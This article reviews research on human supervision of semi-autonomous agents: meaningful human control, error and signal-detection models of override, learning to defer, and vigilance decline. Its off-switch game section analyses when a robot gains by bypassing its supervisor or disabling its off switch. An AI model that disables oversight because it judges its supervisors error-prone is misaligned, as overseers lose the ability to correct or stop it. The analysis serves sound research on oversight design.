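# Human supervision of semi-autonomous agents in moral decisions, and how the interface affects supervisors

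## What it means to supervise a semi-autonomous agent

A semi-autonomous agent is a robot or computer program that makes some decisions itself and leaves others to a supervisor, a person who monitors it and can intervene. Engineers have built or proposed such agents for hospitals, cars, weapons and rescue work, where some decisions affect who gets treatment, who is harmed or whose privacy suffers. Many ethicists and regulators want a person to supervise those decisions. Whether supervision improves them depends partly on the interface, meaning what the agent shows the supervisor and how the supervisor can respond.

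A robot searching a burning office building might find a man with mild injuries in a room that is on fire. It can put out the fire first or bring the man out first. Iron may fall from the roof and block the exit while the robot fights the fire, but the fire may spread if it takes the man out first. A firefighter follows the robot on a screen and can take the decision away from it. Verhagen, Neerincx and Tielman (2025), in *Agent Allocation of Moral Decisions in Human-Agent Teams*, put this choice into a simulation based on the Rotterdam fire brigade's work with its own robot.

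Researchers describe a supervisor's position in relation to a loop of decision and action. A supervisor is *in the loop* if the robot needs a person's approval for each action, and *on the loop* if the person monitors the robot and intervenes when needed. People are *off the loop* if they take no part while the robot is operating. Verhagen, Neerincx and Tielman (2024) give examples in *Meaningful human control and variable autonomy in human-robot teams for firefighting*. A firefighter who steers the robot by remote control is in the loop, and most firefighting robots still worked this way when the paper was written. A firefighter on the loop lets the robot choose its own path and occasionally overrules it. With everyone off the loop, the robot would explore the building and make the moral decisions alone.

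People who are off the loop may still have a great deal of influence, because someone who sets a system's limits well has settled many decisions before it starts. Calvert (2025), in *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control*, recounts a distinction that Amoroso and Tamburrini drew for weapons. Under "boxed" autonomy, a person confines the system in advance to an operational box. Under "denied" autonomy, a person controls every critical event. Under "supervised" autonomy, people watch throughout and intervene when required.

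When a supervisor is on the loop, *allocation* means assigning a decision to the person or to the agent, and *reallocation* means changing that assignment. An *override* replaces the agent's decision with the supervisor's own. *Intervention* covers reallocation, override and any other act by which the supervisor changes what the agent would have done. A firefighter who reallocates a decision may still choose what the robot would have chosen, so the number of reallocations measures how often people stepped in but not whether outcomes improved.

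### When a decision is morally loaded

Putting out a small fire in an empty corridor is a technical decision, but it becomes a moral one if someone is lying at the far end. Under the definition that Verhagen and colleagues adopt in the 2024 paper, a situation is morally sensitive when something a person does or might do can affect someone else's welfare, rights or values, directly or indirectly. Read literally, this covers nearly everything a rescue robot does, since even a detour delays someone. Researchers therefore treat *moral sensitivity* as a matter of degree, and people rate how strongly they think a situation puts someone's welfare, rights or values at stake. A designer can then have the agent make the decisions with low ratings and pass the rest to the supervisor. Because the ratings depend on people's judgments, they can be too low for a choice that looks routine but will lead to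 a death.

Moral decisions are often difficult because two values conflict. *Allocation of moral decision-making in human-agent teams* (van der Waa, van Diggelen and colleagues, 2020) describes a surveillance drone that can profile a passer-by, which reduces privacy, or leave the person alone, which may reduce safety. Its other example is a robot in brain surgery, where continuing a critical step risks brain damage and stopping greatly reduces the patient's life expectancy. Before anyone can weigh these values, someone has to notice that a moral question has come up. The paper uses the term *moral supervision* for recognising such a situation, identifying what is morally at stake, and judging whether it is important enough to need a moral decision. If the supervisor notices nothing, the agent carries on, which settles the question.

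Verhagen and colleagues sort these cases with terms from signal detection theory. If the robot wrongly classes a decision as harmless and keeps it instead of passing it to the supervisor, a supervisor who takes it over scores a hit, and one who lets it pass scores a miss. Taking over a decision that was harmless is a false alarm. They suggest that false alarms matter less for human control. That seems right, though in a fire a false alarm still takes up a firefighter's time.

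To catch the sensitive cases, a supervisor needs *situation awareness*, which means perceiving what is happening, understanding it and anticipating what comes next. For example, a supervisor can see smoke on the screen and understand that the fire is in the next office, but fail to foresee that the exit will soon be blocked.

*Complacency* is checking an automated system less than its actual error rate warrants, a habit that a reliable machine encourages. *Over-reliance* is accepting an agent's decision or advice when it is wrong. A supervisor can over-rely without being complacent, by checking carefully but still accepting the machine's wrong answer. Van den Bosch, Van Diggelen and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Meaningful Human Control in Human–AI Teaming*, mention one likely cause, automation bias, the tendency to favour an automated system's suggestions and ignore information that contradicts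 them. A supervisor can also be complacent for a long time without over-relying, if the machine makes no mistakes in the decisions that go unchecked.

### Meaningful human control

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from the political debate on autonomous weapons, in which campaigners and governments wanted people rather than computers to remain in control of lethal force and morally responsible for it. The principle won wide support, but policymakers and designers had no detailed theory of what it required. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, supplied one that a lot of later work builds on. They started from a theory of ordinary moral responsibility by the philosophers Fischer and Ravizza, under which people are responsible for an act if the process that led to it responds to reasons and is their own. A phobia or a strong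 drug can stop the process from responding to reasons, and brainwashing can make it somebody else's. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extended the theory to processes that run partly through a machine.

They argue that having a person in the loop is not enough. The person may control one part of the system while a more morally important part runs without them, or may have so little information that the job amounts to pressing a button when a light goes on. The person may also be unable to judge what the machine can actually do.

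The *tracking* condition concerns how the system behaves. The system must respond to the human moral reasons that are relevant in the circumstances, and to the facts on which those reasons depend. "Respond" has a strict sense here, which the authors take from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge: being right this time is not enough, because the system would also have to be right if things were different. Let P be the statement that there is a child in the room. The robot tracks P if both of these hold:

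- if P were true, the robot would register a child;
- if P were false, it would not.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven illustrate the failure with an image classifier that told wolves from huskies without a mistake, but did so by detecting the snow in the background of most of the wolf photographs. It would have classified a husky in the snow as a wolf. The condition requires a system to track people's reasons as well as facts. If the fire brigade had good reason to start putting its own crews' safety before a search for victims, the robot's behaviour would have to change accordingly. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that no system will always manage this, and say that how reliable it must be depends on the purpose.

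The reasons a semi-autonomous agent responds to don't have to be its supervisor's. A self-driving car should respond to traffic law as the public authority defines it, and possibly not to its driver's private interpretation. Designers can also make it easier for the agent to respond to the relevant reasons by removing hard cases, for instance by giving automated cars a lane without cyclists or pedestrians.

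The *tracing* condition requires that at least one person who helps to design, program, operate or deploy the system be in a position to understand what it can do and what effects it may have, and also that others may legitimately blame them for those effects. The name comes from cases like drunk driving, where the driver's responsibility for a crash traces back to the earlier choice to drink. The same person must have both kinds of understanding. If programmers know a weapon's limits but regard its use as the commanders' business, while the commanders accept responsibility for its use but overestimate what it can do, nobody satisfies the condition, even though nobody intends any misuse. The result is a *responsibility gap*, a harm for which no one can fairly answer.

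Tracing bears directly on interfaces. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven hold that operators have a duty to check whether a system will let them do what they ought to do, and designers a duty to make this check possible. An interface that hides the robot's limits from the firefighter therefore weakens human control even if the override button works.

*Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams* (2023) defines meaningful human control differently, as an arrangement in which people make all the moral decisions, although a machine may carry out a moral decision that people made beforehand. By that definition, a robot that chose for itself between the fire and the victim would not be under meaningful human control, however well it tracked the brigade's reasons. The same robot could be under meaningful human control on Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's account.

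### The case for letting tracing alone settle responsibility

Veluwenkamp (2022), in *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control*, argues that tracking cannot help identify who is responsible, which is one of the uses its defenders claim for it. The argument begins with an ambiguity in the word "reason". A *motivating* reason is whatever moves a person to act, while a *normative* reason is a fact that counts in favour of acting. Someone who takes an umbrella to work because she wrongly expects rain has a motivating reason to take it but no normative one.

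Veluwenkamp argues that theories of responsibility like Fischer and Ravizza's must be about normative reasons. Even an addict acts on motivating reasons, namely a craving and a belief about what will satisfy it, but cannot act on the facts that count against taking the drug. If the appeal of meaningful human control comes from those theories, then tracking must concern normative reasons too.

But on many moral theories, including classical utilitarianism, normative reasons are the same for everybody. If a victim's danger is a reason for the supervisor to rescue him, it is equally a reason for the robot's designer. A robot that responds to the danger then responds to both people's reasons, so we cannot use tracking to single out either of them as responsible. To solve this problem, Veluwenkamp prefers to keep tracking as a standard for how the system should behave and use tracing alone to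 determine who is responsible.

A defender of the original account could reply that some moral reasons belong to particular people. Many deontologists think so, and distinguish my duty not to steal from a duty to minimise theft. The reply works, but it makes a design standard depend on one side of an old dispute in ethics. Veluwenkamp's remedy avoids that, and it also handles a case from Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven better. In their case, a commander knowingly uses a weapon that cannot comply with the laws of war to gain a military advantage. They conclude that the attack meets both conditions, since the weapon responds to the reasons of the person who deploys it, even though those reasons are wrong. It is strange to count this as tracking moral reasons. If tracking concerns good reasons, the weapon fails the tracking condition, and the commander is still plainly to blame because her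 understanding of the weapon makes the attack traceable to her.

### Four things that "better supervision" can mean

Suppose a fire brigade announces that a new interface has improved supervision. The claim could mean any of the following:

- fewer decisions have wrong outcomes, so that more victims survive;
- decisions fit the official ethical guidelines more closely;
- decisions fit the supervisor's own values more closely;
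- there is a person whom others can fairly hold responsible, because that person had the understanding, the time and the means to act.

van der Waa, Verdult and colleagues (2021), in *Moral Decision Making in Human-Agent Teams*, separate guidelines from personal values on the ground that people can stay within the rules and still be disrespectful, dishonest or disloyal. The two also differ in how easily researchers can get at them. A guideline is a written document, while a person's values have to come from questions, such as whether the team's behaviour seemed ethically appropriate. Van den Bosch and colleagues measure patient survival separately from both. They also warn that compliance with guidelines is weak evidence of control, because a system can follow the rules by coincidence.

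Both groups also measure whether supervisors *feel* in control, which falls under none of the four meanings. This feeling matters to the people who do the work and may affect whether they intervene, but a supervisor can feel in control of a process that is going badly.

A case from Van den Bosch and colleagues shows how the meanings can conflict. In a simulated epidemic with few hospital beds, the guidelines assign a severely ill but relatively fit patient to intensive care. The person in charge expects this patient to survive on an ordinary ward and sends him there, to keep the intensive-care bed free for somebody who arrives in a worse state. The decision breaks the guideline for this patient and may save another patient's life. Researchers will record an error if they score compliance case by case, but may record good judgement if they count survivors.

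Having a person who is fully responsible also does not guarantee a good outcome, since the commander who uses the unlawful weapon is fully responsible for a wrongful attack. People can also be blamed for outcomes they could not control. *Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams* applies the term "moral crumple zone" to designs that leave people too little time or situation awareness to intervene, then make them scapegoats for the system's faults. If the firefighter at the screen has two seconds to choose and no view of the roof, it is unfair to hold them responsible for the blocked exit, even if the log shows that a person approved the decision.

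## When a supervisor's overrides reduce wrong decisions

Better supervision can mean four things, and fewer wrong outcomes is the easiest of them to quantify. EDPS (2025), guidance from the European Data Protection Supervisor, defines effective human oversight as involvement with a tangible, positive impact on outcomes. Supervisors have that impact if they correct more mistakes by the agent than they introduce themselves.

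Suppose every decision has two options, one right and one wrong. Overriding a wrong decision then makes it right, and overriding a right one makes it wrong. Four quantities determine how often the team errs:

- $e$, the agent's error rate;
- $a$, the share of decisions that the supervisor examines;
- $h$, the probability that the supervisor overrides a wrong decision after examining it;
- $f$, the probability that the supervisor overrides a right decision after examining it.

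The supervisor corrects a share $aeh$ of all decisions and spoils a share $a(1-e)f$, so the team's error rate is

$$e - a\,[\,e h - (1-e) f\,]$$

Review therefore reduces errors only if $eh$ exceeds $(1-e)f$. If $eh$ is less than $(1-e)f$, a supervisor who examines more decisions (a larger $a$) adds more errors.

The numbers below are invented for illustration. The supervisor has $h = 0.6$ and $f = 0.05$ and seems competent, since they catch 60% of errors and leave 95% of right decisions alone.

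| Per 1,000 decisions | Wrong at first | Corrected | Spoiled | Wrong at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent errs 10% of the time, supervisor reviews everything | 100 | 60 | 45 | 85 |
| Agent errs 2% of the time, supervisor reviews everything | 20 | 12 | 49 | 57 |
| Agent errs 10% of the time, supervisor reviews a random fifth | 100 | 12 | 9 | 97 |
| Agent errs 10% of the time, hands over the fifth that holds 70% of its errors | 100 | 42 | 6.5 | 64.5 |
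| Agent errs 2% of the time, hands over the fifth that holds 70% of its errors | 20 | 8.4 | 9.3 | 20.9 |

When the same supervisor reviews every decision, an agent error rate of 10% falls to 8.5%, but a rate of 2% rises to 5.7%. In 1,000 decisions, the better agent leaves only 20 wrong ones to correct and 980 right ones that the supervisor might change by mistake. Review reduces errors only if the agent's error rate is above $f/(f+h)$, here about 7.7%, where $f$ is the share of right decisions the supervisor makes wrong and $h$ is the share of wrong decisions the supervisor corrects.

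Selective handover does much better than full review, reducing the error rate from 10% to 6.45%. The agent hands over a fifth of its decisions, and 35% of its provisional choices in that fifth are wrong, far above the break-even point. In the other four fifths only 3.75% are wrong, so a supervisor who reviewed those as well would correct 18 wrong choices and overturn 38.5 right ones for every 1,000 decisions the agent faces. Even selective handover slightly raises the error rate of the 2% agent, because only 7% of the choices it hands over are wrong, which is below the break-even point.

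The cases an agent finds hard may also be hard for people. If $h$ fell to 0.3 on the decisions handed over, the team's error rate would be 8.55%, about the same as under full review with $h$ at 0.6.

A supervised agent should therefore be compared with an unsupervised one. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, call for the same comparison in scalable oversight, the search for ways people can check AI models more capable than themselves. They want tests of whether a checking procedure outperforms deferring to the model. They also reanalysed data from earlier, more optimistic work on simple procedures, and found that the human evaluators probably did well partly because they had knowledge the models lacked. That advantage shrinks as models improve, so $h$ would fall along with $e$.

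### What the error model leaves out

The formula counts all mistakes equally. If they are weighted by harm, review helps when $e h L_w > (1-e) f L_r$, where $L_w$ is the harm from leaving a wrong decision in place and $L_r$ is the harm from reversing a right one. With the 2% agent, the supervisor reverses about four right decisions for each wrong one corrected, so review is still worthwhile if $L_w$ is more than four times $L_r$. If the robot's typical error leaves a victim in a burning room and the supervisor's typical error causes a half-minute delay, many unnecessary overrides are acceptable.

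The formula also assumes that everyone agrees which decisions are wrong. In the simulated epidemic, the same overrides could give different values of $e$, $h$ and $f$ depending on whether decisions are scored by the guideline or by the number of survivors.

Finally, the formula holds $h$ and $a$ constant, but they can change as supervisors get tired and fall behind, for reasons the next section covers. If reviewing all 1,000 decisions instead of 200 lowered $h$ from 0.6 to 0.4, the 10% agent would end up with 10.5% of its decisions wrong, compared with 10% without a supervisor.

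### Sensitivity and the criterion

*Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) proposes using signal detection theory to explain what determines $h$ and $f$. The signal is an error by the agent, either an inaccuracy or an unfair output. A supervisor who examines a decision forms an impression of how suspicious it looks. Wrong decisions look more suspicious on average, but the distributions for right and wrong decisions overlap, so some right decisions look more suspicious than some wrong ones.

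*Sensitivity*, written $d'$, is the distance between the averages of the two distributions, measured in standard deviations. The *criterion*, $c$, is the level of suspicion above which the supervisor overrides. Langer and colleagues use the term response bias for the related tendency to report an error given the same evidence. If both distributions are bell curves of equal width, we can recover both quantities from the override rates:

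$$d' = Z(h) - Z(f), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[\,Z(h) + Z(f)\,]$$

$Z$ converts a probability into a position on the standard bell curve. The supervisor in the table has a $d'$ of about 1.9 and a $c$ of about 0.7. Lowering the criterion, $c$, raises both $h$ and $f$. To catch more errors without overriding more right decisions, the supervisor needs a higher sensitivity, $d'$, which might come from better information or more time.

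For a given sensitivity there is a best criterion. Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, give the standard formula, which in the notation used here is

$$\beta^* = \frac{1-e}{e} \times \frac{L_r}{L_w}$$

The supervisor should override when the evidence is at least $\beta^*$ times as likely to come from a wrong decision as from a right one. This threshold rises as the agent's errors become rarer, and falls as missing an error does more harm. If a missed error and a mistaken override are equally harmful, the threshold is 9 for an agent that is wrong 10% of the time and 49 for one that is wrong 2% of the time. The supervisor in the table overrides at about 3.7, which would suit an agent that is wrong 21% of the time.

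If that supervisor moved to the best criterion with no gain in sensitivity, reviewing every decision would lower the 10% agent's error rate to 7.4% and the 2% agent's to 1.9%. A supervisor using the best criterion can't increase errors on average, because that criterion may be never to override. But with the 2% agent, the supervisor would have to review a thousand decisions to reduce wrong decisions by little more than one.

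People rarely know the agent's error rate. In laboratory studies they do become more cautious as signals become rarer, but usually not by enough.

Regulation may push supervisors the other way. The European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to help human overseers stay aware of automation bias. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) warns that such measures could lead people to discount the system's output too much, and suggests that the Act may tolerate this to preserve human autonomy. A warning that only makes supervisors more suspicious lowers their criterion, and the table shows how much this worsens decisions when the agent is usually right.

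Interfaces can also shift the criterion unintentionally. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (Benk and Miller, 2026), 290 people judged whether a set of 16 words contained a particular theme. One group had no AI assistance, and another got help with the evidence but no recommendation. The other three got a recommendation that was right 70% of the time, either alone, with an explanation, or with tools for exploring alternatives. Overall accuracy and sensitivity did not differ significantly between the groups. But the three groups that saw a recommendation needed less evidence to say that a theme was present, with criteria 0.19 to 0.34 lower than that of the unaided group. The group that got help with the evidence but no recommendation showed no significant shift, though it took 48.5 seconds per puzzle, compared with 28.9 for the group that saw a recommendation alone.

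A hit in this experiment meant finding a theme, not catching a mistake by the AI, so the experiment doesn't directly estimate $h$ or $f$. Each person also did only 20 puzzles, so the individual estimates are rough. The experiment does show that a study that reports only accuracy can miss a change in the kinds of mistakes people make. Participants who knew more about the task had higher sensitivity, but their knowledge had no detectable effect on their criterion.

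Raising sensitivity is harder than shifting the criterion. In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, researchers required some physicians to make their own assessment as well as see the AI's. This took longer and did not make their oversight more effective. The paper suggests that malfunctions may be hard for physicians to detect from their position, and that hospitals and developers with monitoring tools are better placed to notice them across many patients. More information doesn't necessarily help. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), which concerns language models that review other systems' work, distinguishes two possible effects of a long record of the steps behind an answer. The record may be convincing enough to make errors harder to spot, which lowers sensitivity, or it may give the reviewer more to doubt, which raises false alarms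 on correct work.

Langer and colleagues point out that someone has to choose a standard of fairness before anyone can count how many unfair decisions a supervisor catches. Giving the last hospital bed to the sickest patient looks fair by a standard based on need, but unfair by one that gives every patient an equal chance. A supervisor whose standard differs from the researcher's will seem poor at detecting unfairness, however carefully they review the decisions.

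### Learning to defer

The table showed that a great deal depends on which decisions reach the supervisor. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, study software that learns both to make predictions and to recognise the cases it should leave to a person. If all errors are equally bad, the best rule is to defer on a case with features $x$ whenever

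$$\max_y P(Y = y \mid x) \;\le\; P(M = Y \mid x)$$

$Y$ is the right answer and $M$ is the expert's answer. The left side is the probability that the machine's best guess is right, and the right side is the probability that the expert is right on cases like this one. If the expert is right 85% of the time on some kind of X-ray, the machine should classify an image of that kind itself when its best guess is 90% likely to be right, and hand the image to the expert when that probability is only 70%.

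This rule applies the earlier condition to each kind of case instead of to the whole workload. If the supervisor sees the agent's choice before deciding, the final decision is right with probability $eh + (1-e)(1-f)$. That is at least $1-e$, the agent's own chance of being right, exactly when $eh$ is at least $(1-e)f$.

Deferring takes a supervisor's time, so designers can also require the expert to be more accurate than the machine by some margin before the machine defers. *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer* (2026) includes a penalty of this kind to keep the machine from deferring too often. With a margin of 10 percentage points, the machine would keep a case on which it is 80% likely to be right and the expert 85%. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) lets the expert's reliability change over time. With this approach, a firefighter might receive fewer decisions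 in the sixth hour of a shift than in the first.

Mozannar and Sontag also show that the machine that is most accurate alone may not be the best one to pair with an expert. In their toy example, the data come from two groups, the machine can only separate categories with a straight line, and the expert classifies the larger group perfectly. If engineers train the machine alone, it has to fit one line to both groups, and that line probably suits neither. If they train it together with the rule for deferring to the expert, it can leave the larger group to the expert and learn to classify the smaller one properly.

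The rule has a serious weakness for moral decisions, because the training data must contain the right answers. If those come from an official guideline, the machine learns when people follow the guideline better than it does. The rule also leaves a decision with the machine whenever the machine is more accurate, regardless of who ought to decide. This conflicts with any definition of meaningful human control that reserves moral decisions for people. A designer who holds that view can instead have the agent hand over decisions based on how morally sensitive they are.

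### The off-switch game

Learning to defer assumes that the agent will let the supervisor overrule it. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) considers a robot that could disable its off switch, and works out when the robot would do better by leaving the switch enabled.

The robot has an action in mind whose value to the person is $U$. It does not know $U$, but assigns probabilities to the possible values and picks whatever has the highest expected value for the person. It can act at once and bypass her, it can propose the action and wait, or it can switch itself off, which has a value of 0. If it waits, she either lets it go ahead or switches it off. Let $\pi(U)$ be the probability that she lets it go ahead when the value is $U$. The robot's gain from waiting, compared with its best alternative, is

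$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}[\,\pi(U)\,U\,] - \max\{\mathbb{E}[U],\, 0\}$$

If the supervisor is perfectly rational, she allows the action when $U$ is positive and stops it when $U$ is negative. Waiting for her decision is then never worse for the robot than the alternatives, and it is strictly better if the robot is uncertain whether $U$ is positive or negative, because her choice gives it information about $U$. A switch tripped at random, for example by lightning, gives no such information, so the robot gains nothing by waiting.

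An invented example shows how human error reduces the gain. Suppose the robot gives the action an 80% chance of being worth +10 and a 20% chance of being worth −20. Acting at once has an expected value of 4. Waiting for a perfect supervisor has an expected value of 8, because she blocks the bad case, so $\Delta$ is 4. Now suppose she chooses wrongly with probability $q$ in either case. The gain falls to $4 - 12q$, which reaches zero when she is wrong a third of the time. If she is wrong more often than that, a robot that cares only about her interests should bypass her. This is the error model with unequal harms, where $e$ is 0.2, $h$ is $1-q$, $f$ is $q$, the harm from a missed error is 20 and the harm from a needless shutdown is 10.

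Hadfield-Menell and colleagues derive a more general version for a robot whose beliefs about $U$ form a bell curve with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$:

$$\Delta = \sigma^2\, \mathbb{E}[\pi'(U)] - |\mu| \Pr(C)$$

Here $\pi'(U)$ is the slope of $\pi$, which measures how much more likely she is to allow an action as its value rises, and $C$ is the event that she goes against the robot's best guess. The gain from deferring grows with the robot's uncertainty and with how closely her choices follow the action's actual value. It shrinks when the robot has strong grounds for its guess and she often contradicts it. A robot that is certain of $U$ has reason to defer only to someone who never errs. The paper's example is a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, where a big red off switch would be irresponsible.

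In the paper's model, making a robot very uncertain about $U$ to keep people in control also makes it less useful, and the loss is steeper when the robot has more actions to choose from. The model also assumes that the person's choice is the robot's only source of information about $U$. With another source, the robot might do better to disable the switch, learn what it needs and then decide for itself.

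The result holds for a robot that aims to serve the person's interests and is uncertain what they are. A robot with a fixed and wrong objective gains nothing by deferring, and one that overestimates human error will bypass supervisors it should have deferred to. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) adds explicit shutdown instructions to the game. In this version, the designer wants a robot that neither blocks nor causes a shutdown, and still works properly when nobody tries to stop it.

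### Measuring a person's share of the outcome

Even a supervisor who has a working override may have little influence on what happens. Douer and Meyer measure this influence with information theory. Let $Y$ be the machine's classification, for example "target" or "not a target", and let $Z$ be the final action. The person's share of causal responsibility is

$$\text{Resp}(Z) = \frac{H(Z \mid Y)}{H(Z)}$$

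$H(Z)$ is the entropy of the final action, the average uncertainty about it in bits. $H(Z \mid Y)$ is the uncertainty that remains for someone who knows what the machine indicated. In the model, all of this remaining uncertainty comes from the person.

Suppose the machine indicates each of two options half the time. If the supervisor always follows it, $Y$ determines $Z$ and the share is 0. If the supervisor overrides one decision in ten, spread evenly over the two options, $H(Z)$ is 1 bit and $H(Z \mid Y)$ is 0.47 bits, so the share is 47%. If the supervisor ignores the machine and tosses a coin, the share is 100%.

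The coin-tosser example shows that the measure does not reflect how well the person decides. With the same even split between options, the supervisor who took the 2% agent to 5.7% would have a share of 33%. The measure can also miss a person's influence entirely. Someone who reverses every indication changes the action every time, but has a share of 0 because the action can still be predicted perfectly from the machine's output.

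Douer and Meyer apply the measure to a simplified weapon system with a perfectly rational operator who knows how good the machine is. In their results, the operator's share depends most on how sensitive the machine is relative to the operator. When the machine is more than twice as sensitive, the operator's share falls below 20%, and at more than three times it is close to zero. When the two are equally sensitive, the share is 40–60% if both are good and 60–80% if both are poor, because a poor machine adds little to the operator's own judgement. The share also rises if the operator and the designers disagree strongly about how bad different errors are. When the machine is three times as sensitive, a large disagreement raises the share from under 10% to 40–50%.

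In this model, it makes no difference whether the operator is in the loop or on the loop, because the operator gets the same information and has the final say either way. But the model ignores time, and an operator who has two seconds to abort an attack is in a very different position from one whose approval is needed before the attack can proceed.

Douer and Meyer conclude that simply requiring a person in the loop can be misleading, because operators who hardly affected an outcome may become "moral crumple zones" who take the blame for it. Under the tracing condition, a commander who understood the machine and chose to deploy it can still be responsible for an attack to which the operator contributed almost nothing.

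## How attention falls when people monitor a reliable machine

In monitoring experiments, people become less likely to catch errors as a session goes on, and their chance of catching one also depends on what else they have to do. Most of these experiments used tasks with no moral importance, such as watching a clock hand, flying a simulated aircraft or checking computer code, but they show how attention changes when a machine rarely needs correcting. People might stay more attentive when lives are at stake, but few researchers have tested this. *Change in Human (Moral) Decision-Making and Performance with Intelligent Machines* (2023), a review, notes that most research on moral dilemmas and autonomous systems concerns which values to build into the machines, not how the machines affect people's own moral decisions.

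### The vigilance decrement

The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to study why people on watch missed signals. In his clock test, reported in 1948, participants watched a pointer move round a dial in single steps and reported the occasional double step. Their accuracy fell by about 10% in the first half hour and then more slowly over the rest of a two-hour session. This decline in detecting rare events during a monitoring session is called the *vigilance decrement*.

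Other laboratories found the same pattern. *The vigilance decrement* (2025), a review of 75 years of this research, reproduces three detection curves from tasks with about 30 signals an hour. In one, the share of signals detected falls from about 85% to 75%. In the other two, it falls from around 70% to just above 50%, over 80 minutes in one case and two hours in the other.

Mackworth also found that the decline shrank or disappeared when people took a half-hour break, received a telephone call in the middle of the session, or got feedback on their performance. Urging them to be especially attentive had no effect, which is a bad sign for interfaces that rely on reminders to stay alert.

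A person may report fewer signals because of lower sensitivity or a higher criterion. In 1963, Broadbent and Gregory concluded that the criterion rises as people become more cautious, although detections did not decline in their study. The same year, J. Mackworth and Taylor found that sensitivity fell. Their participants had to respond every five seconds, while Broadbent and Gregory's responded about once a minute or less. Some researchers inferred that slow tasks raise the criterion and that fast tasks also lower sensitivity. According to *The vigilance decrement*, recent work has challenged the claim that fast tasks lower sensitivity, partly because false alarms are so rare in many of the studies.

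The person may also stop looking. Someone who daydreams for five minutes reports no real signals and no false ones. Averaged over a session, this looks much like a higher criterion combined with lower sensitivity, even if the person's judgement is as good as ever when they are watching. The difference matters to designers because a clearer display helps someone who can no longer tell a wrong decision from a right one, but not someone who isn't looking.

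In 1969 Baddeley and Colquhoun showed participants a row of six discs every two seconds and asked them to report when one disc was slightly larger than the rest. A larger disc appeared in 2% to 36% of the rows, depending on the condition. When larger discs were common, participants caught more of them but also raised more false alarms. As the session went on, participants became less willing to report a larger disc, especially when they were rare, though their ability to tell when one was present stayed the same. The supervisor of a very good agent sees errors as rarely as participants in the 2% condition saw larger discs, or even more rarely.

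### Three explanations and the remedies they imply

One theory is that watching for rare signals is hard work that uses up a limited mental resource faster than it recovers. If so, rest and clearer displays should improve detection, and any extra task should make it worse.

A rival explanation is that monitoring demands too little to keep people's attention, so their minds wander. If that is right, supervisors need more to occupy them, such as an occasional task or more varied information.

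People may instead direct their attention to where it seems useful, so they check less after an hour of finding no errors. If this explanation is right, they should check more if errors become more frequent, if missing an error has worse consequences, or if someone tells them what they have missed, but rest should make little difference.

Mackworth's results don't settle which account is right. The benefit of a half-hour break fits the resource account, but a telephone call is hardly a rest, so its benefit fits mind-wandering better. Feedback helped and urging people to concentrate didn't, as one would expect if people allocate effort according to the reward they expect from it, since urging changes neither the number of signals nor the reward for finding them. In a 1958 experiment by Jenkins, breaks of 30 seconds every five minutes greatly reduced the decline, which either the resource account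 or mind-wandering can explain. More than one of these processes probably operates, and their relative importance may differ between a quiet control room and a busy fire.

### Complacency when there are other tasks

Studying supervisors who have other work to do is a better test of the payoff account, because attending to one task then leaves less attention for the others. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, had 40 people use a flight simulator for four 30-minute sessions. Participants steered and managed fuel by hand while an automated routine checked for system malfunctions, and they had to notice any it missed. The routine's reliability stayed constant for some participants, at either a high or a low level, and switched between the two every ten minutes for others.

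After about 20 minutes, people using automation with constant reliability detected substantially fewer of its failures than people using automation whose reliability kept changing. When monitoring was their only task, people detected failures very efficiently, and the automation's reliability made no difference.

Mind-wandering is a poor explanation of this, because the people with the least to do performed best. The payoff account is more convincing, since steering goes wrong within seconds if the pilot looks away, while checking the automated gauges takes time and rarely reveals a problem. When the automation's reliability varies, people have a reason to keep checking. But a half-hour session is short, and someone who is only monitoring might still lose focus in the third hour.

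The experiment measured missed failures, which alone do not establish complacency. One would also need to know how often it was worth checking the gauges, given the demands of steering and managing fuel. A pilot who checks them that often will still miss some failures. The same applies to a firefighter who watches a robot while directing a crew.

Having other tasks makes the problem worse, but it can occur without them. *Change in Human (Moral) Decision-Making and Performance with Intelligent Machines* describes omission errors, in which people fail to act because the machine raised no alarm, among people who were reading mammograms with computer assistance and had nothing else to do. Mammograms may differ from gauges in this respect because a malfunction on a gauge is obvious to anyone who looks, while a tumour can be ambiguous even under close inspection, so the reader treats the lack of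 an alarm as evidence that there is no tumour.

Training can help people recognise faults, but this is of limited use if they have stopped looking for them. At a 1961 symposium on vigilance, one researcher reported that a day's practice increased correct detections and reduced false ones, which means that sensitivity improved. But trained pilots in a simulator still made omission errors, and commission errors, in which they acted on wrong information from the system.

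### Losing track of the situation

People who only watch a process may also understand it less well when they have to take over. In one navigation experiment, people who had relied on an expert system made decisions more slowly after it failed, and the delay was associated with low situation awareness. People who had kept more control lost less awareness. Awareness probably fell because people went from actively working out where they were to passively receiving the answer.

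Kaber and Endsley (1997), in *Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation*, asked which parts of a job a person should keep. They divided control into monitoring, generating options, selecting one and implementing it, and defined ten levels of automation by assigning these functions to the person, the computer or both. Thirty students had to eliminate coloured boxes of various sizes before the boxes reached the centre of a screen. There were too many to eliminate them all, so the students needed a strategy. In two of the four ten-minute trials, the automation failed three times and left them in manual control for a minute. In the other two, the simulation froze at random moments while the students answered questions about what was happening and what would happen next.

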